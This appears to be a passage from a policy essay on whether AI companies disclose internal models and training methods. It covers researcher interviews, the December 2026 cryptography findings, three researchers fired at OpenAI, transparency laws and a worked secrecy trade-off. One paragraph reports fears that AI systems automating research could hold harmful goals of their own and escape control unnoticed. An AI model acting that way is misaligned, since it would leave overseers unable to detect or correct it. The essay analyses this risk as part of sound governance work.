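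Researchers had expected this. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to reserve more of their advanced coding and research models for internal use. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models able to do AI research, ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the circumstances.

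The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that a release would help competitors. Ten people mentioned scarce compute. One of them suggested that $100,000 of compute might produce research worth $1 million in salaries, so a company would then lose money by selling that compute to customers. But ten people thought companies would have to release their best models to earn revenue and satisfy investors. A company could keep its best model secret and still earn revenue by selling a weaker model trained on the best one's outputs. Customers would then know that the company had made progress, but not how much.

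The sample is small and probably not typical. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, only 14% of whom agreed, and recruited some of them for having already written about AI that improves itself.

*When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us* (Bengio and Stix, 2025) argues that companies' private development of AI is a serious threat to society. Yoshua Bengio helped to invent attention, and Charlotte Stix studies AI governance at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Stix and several colleagues had explained the reasoning at greater length in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). They feared that a company might automate its research with AI systems that had harmful goals of their own, and that nobody outside would notice until the systems were beyond control. They also feared that a company whose research had accelerated in private might gain enough power to escape democratic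 control before anyone could respond.

Both dangers depend on a large hidden lead. If competitors are only weeks behind, as the double proofs of October and November suggest, one company is less likely to become so powerful alone. But then several companies could have dangerous models that the public doesn't know about.

### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced weaknesses in internet cryptography that they had found while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. The companies didn't name the affected algorithms, and said they were "not publishing our methods or exact discovery timelines".

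Anthropic was far more open in July, when it described two attacks in detail, one on a proposed signature scheme, HAWK, and the other on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) notes that neither attack affected systems in use. The December findings do affect such systems, which is a good reason to withhold the details.

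The public had heard rumours first. On 1 December, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reported that they had been building for two weeks. Aaronson made them more credible by writing that he was "virtually certain" that Anthropic and OpenAI had one or more "bombshells" about code-breaking (quoted in *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears*, Newsroom America, 2026). As others repeated the story, it turned into a claim that AI had broken RSA, a widely used encryption method.

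On 27 November, Aaronson wrote in *Every call* (2026) that he had specific information about a coming theoretical result that would endanger no current system. He had also heard endless rumours of more dangerous discoveries, but had nothing specific about them. Over the following weekend, Elon Musk said that he had heard similar rumours. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* that by Monday, 30 November, Germany's cybersecurity agency was examining claims that somebody had broken RSA-2048, a standard version of RSA.

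The theoretical result leaked after Charles Hoskinson, one of the cryptographers Anthropic had briefed, posted a hash of the title of the company's forthcoming paper. A hash function turns any text into a short code that nobody can practically reverse. Hoskinson could later reveal the title, and anyone could hash it to confirm that he had known it. But *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that an observer recovered the title early by using AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched the hash.

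Adding a long random number to the title would have prevented this. With that precaution, a company could also publish a hash of a training method's description on the day the method first works, then reveal the description a year later. Outsiders could then measure how long the company had kept the method secret, which they usually have to guess.

Anthropic released four papers that Monday. One described how a future quantum computer could attack two of the new encryption standards designed to resist such machines, but the attack would take an impossibly large number of operations. The other three supported the security of such encryption. The papers seemed to explain the rumours. But two days later, the US National Security Agency urged a faster move to the new standards because AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Tangermann (2026),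 in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, noted that this reopened the question of what lay behind the rumours. The companies confirmed the findings on Saturday.

The rumours were right that the companies had found something more serious than the theoretical result, but apparently wrong about what it was. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048. Outsiders would therefore have been wrong to dismiss the rumours after reading Monday's papers, or to panic about RSA. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrency prices plunged that week while investors tried to understand the warnings.

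Outsiders still can't say how long the companies kept the findings secret, because the joint statement gives only "recent months". The statement may have helped rivals a little, because it says the newer standards rely on different mathematics without the same weaknesses, which suggests that other researchers should look at the older systems.

The case is only weak evidence that a company would announce a training breakthrough. A flaw in encryption threatens everyone who uses it, including the company that found it, and cryptographers have long-standing customs for warning the people affected. Millions of organisations also have to replace their own software, so the companies could not fix the problem privately. A company with a new training method has no users to warn and has a commercial reason to stay silent.

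### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees sometimes tell outsiders what their company doesn't, but they risk their jobs. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

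The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the independent evaluator. He said talking to METR was part of the job. The researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

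Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. Whoever is right, other employees may become more cautious about talking to evaluators, who depend on staff to explain results that a company's formal reports leave out.

### What the law makes developers disclose

Almost all the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues favoured some kind of transparency rules. California, New York and the European Union now have such rules, but these focus on the risks of models rather than the methods used to build them.

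California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and its main duties fall on companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models internally, normally every three months. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and it lets companies remove trade secrets from what they publish.

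SB 53 doesn't require a company to report a new training method, because the method is not a safety incident. A company's summary of internal risks, which goes to officials rather than the public, might reveal that a model had become much better at hacking, but the company doesn't have to explain why.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing changes that brought it closer to California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report safety incidents within 72 hours but, as in California, they won't have to report new training methods.

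The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the binding AI Act. Companies that sign it keep a record of each model's architecture and training, including the main techniques and the reasons for important design choices, and give that record to the EU's AI Office on request. For the most powerful models, they also send the office a report explaining how they developed each model and how it differs from their earlier ones.

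A new training method would therefore belong in the European documents. But the description can be general, officials must keep it confidential, and the duties normally begin only when a company puts the model on the European market. In the example of Aster and Birch, Aster's method works in January and its product comes out in July. European officials might not learn about the method until July, when customers could already see that Aster had found something. If Aster never released the model, officials might never learn about the method.

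### Bostrom's trade-off

More disclosure is not always safer. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that openness about safety techniques and a developer's goals is probably good. He argued that openness about scientific methods, source code and perhaps capabilities could be harmful, because it would bring competitors closer together just as AI became very powerful. A developer that is far ahead can pause to make its system safe, but one with a rival close behind may lose its lead if it pauses.

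*Racing to the precipice*, an earlier paper by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, supports the doubt about capabilities. In its model, competing teams tended to take more risks when they knew one another's progress, because a team that knew it was slightly behind could cut back on safety to catch up.

But secrecy also shortens the warning that everyone else gets. Suppose that Birch, knowing nothing about Aster's method, would find it 24 months after Aster did. News that the method works would cut the time Birch still needed to a third. If Aster keeps quiet for c months and then announces the result but not the method, the replication lag is (24 − c)/3 months. Aster's sole use of the method lasts

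c + (24 − c)/3 = 8 + 2c/3 months.

| Concealment period | Public warning | Aster's sole use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 12 months | 4 months | 16 months |
| 18 months | 2 months | 20 months |

Each extra month of secrecy gives Aster 20 more days alone with the method and costs the public about ten days of warning.

Publishing the recipe would not give the public more time. If Aster published it on the first day and Birch needed two months to make it work, the public would have two months' warning, compared with eight if Aster announced the result but withheld the method.

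Whether any announcement date gives both Aster and the public enough time depends on how much time each needs. If Aster needs ten months for safety work and the public needs six to prepare, Aster can meet both needs by announcing its result between the third and sixth months. If the safety work takes 14 months, Aster must keep the result secret for at least nine, which leaves the public at most five months to prepare.

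Aster could reduce the conflict by telling a government in confidence on the first day, as Anthropic and OpenAI did soon after finding the weaknesses in encryption. But officials can't do everything in secret, because banks and hospitals won't replace their encryption until somebody tells them to.

The calculation also assumes that Aster spends its lead on safety. Some employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would choose profits instead. If Aster devotes only a quarter of that lead to safety work, a year of secrecy adds two months of safety work and gives everyone else four months less warning.
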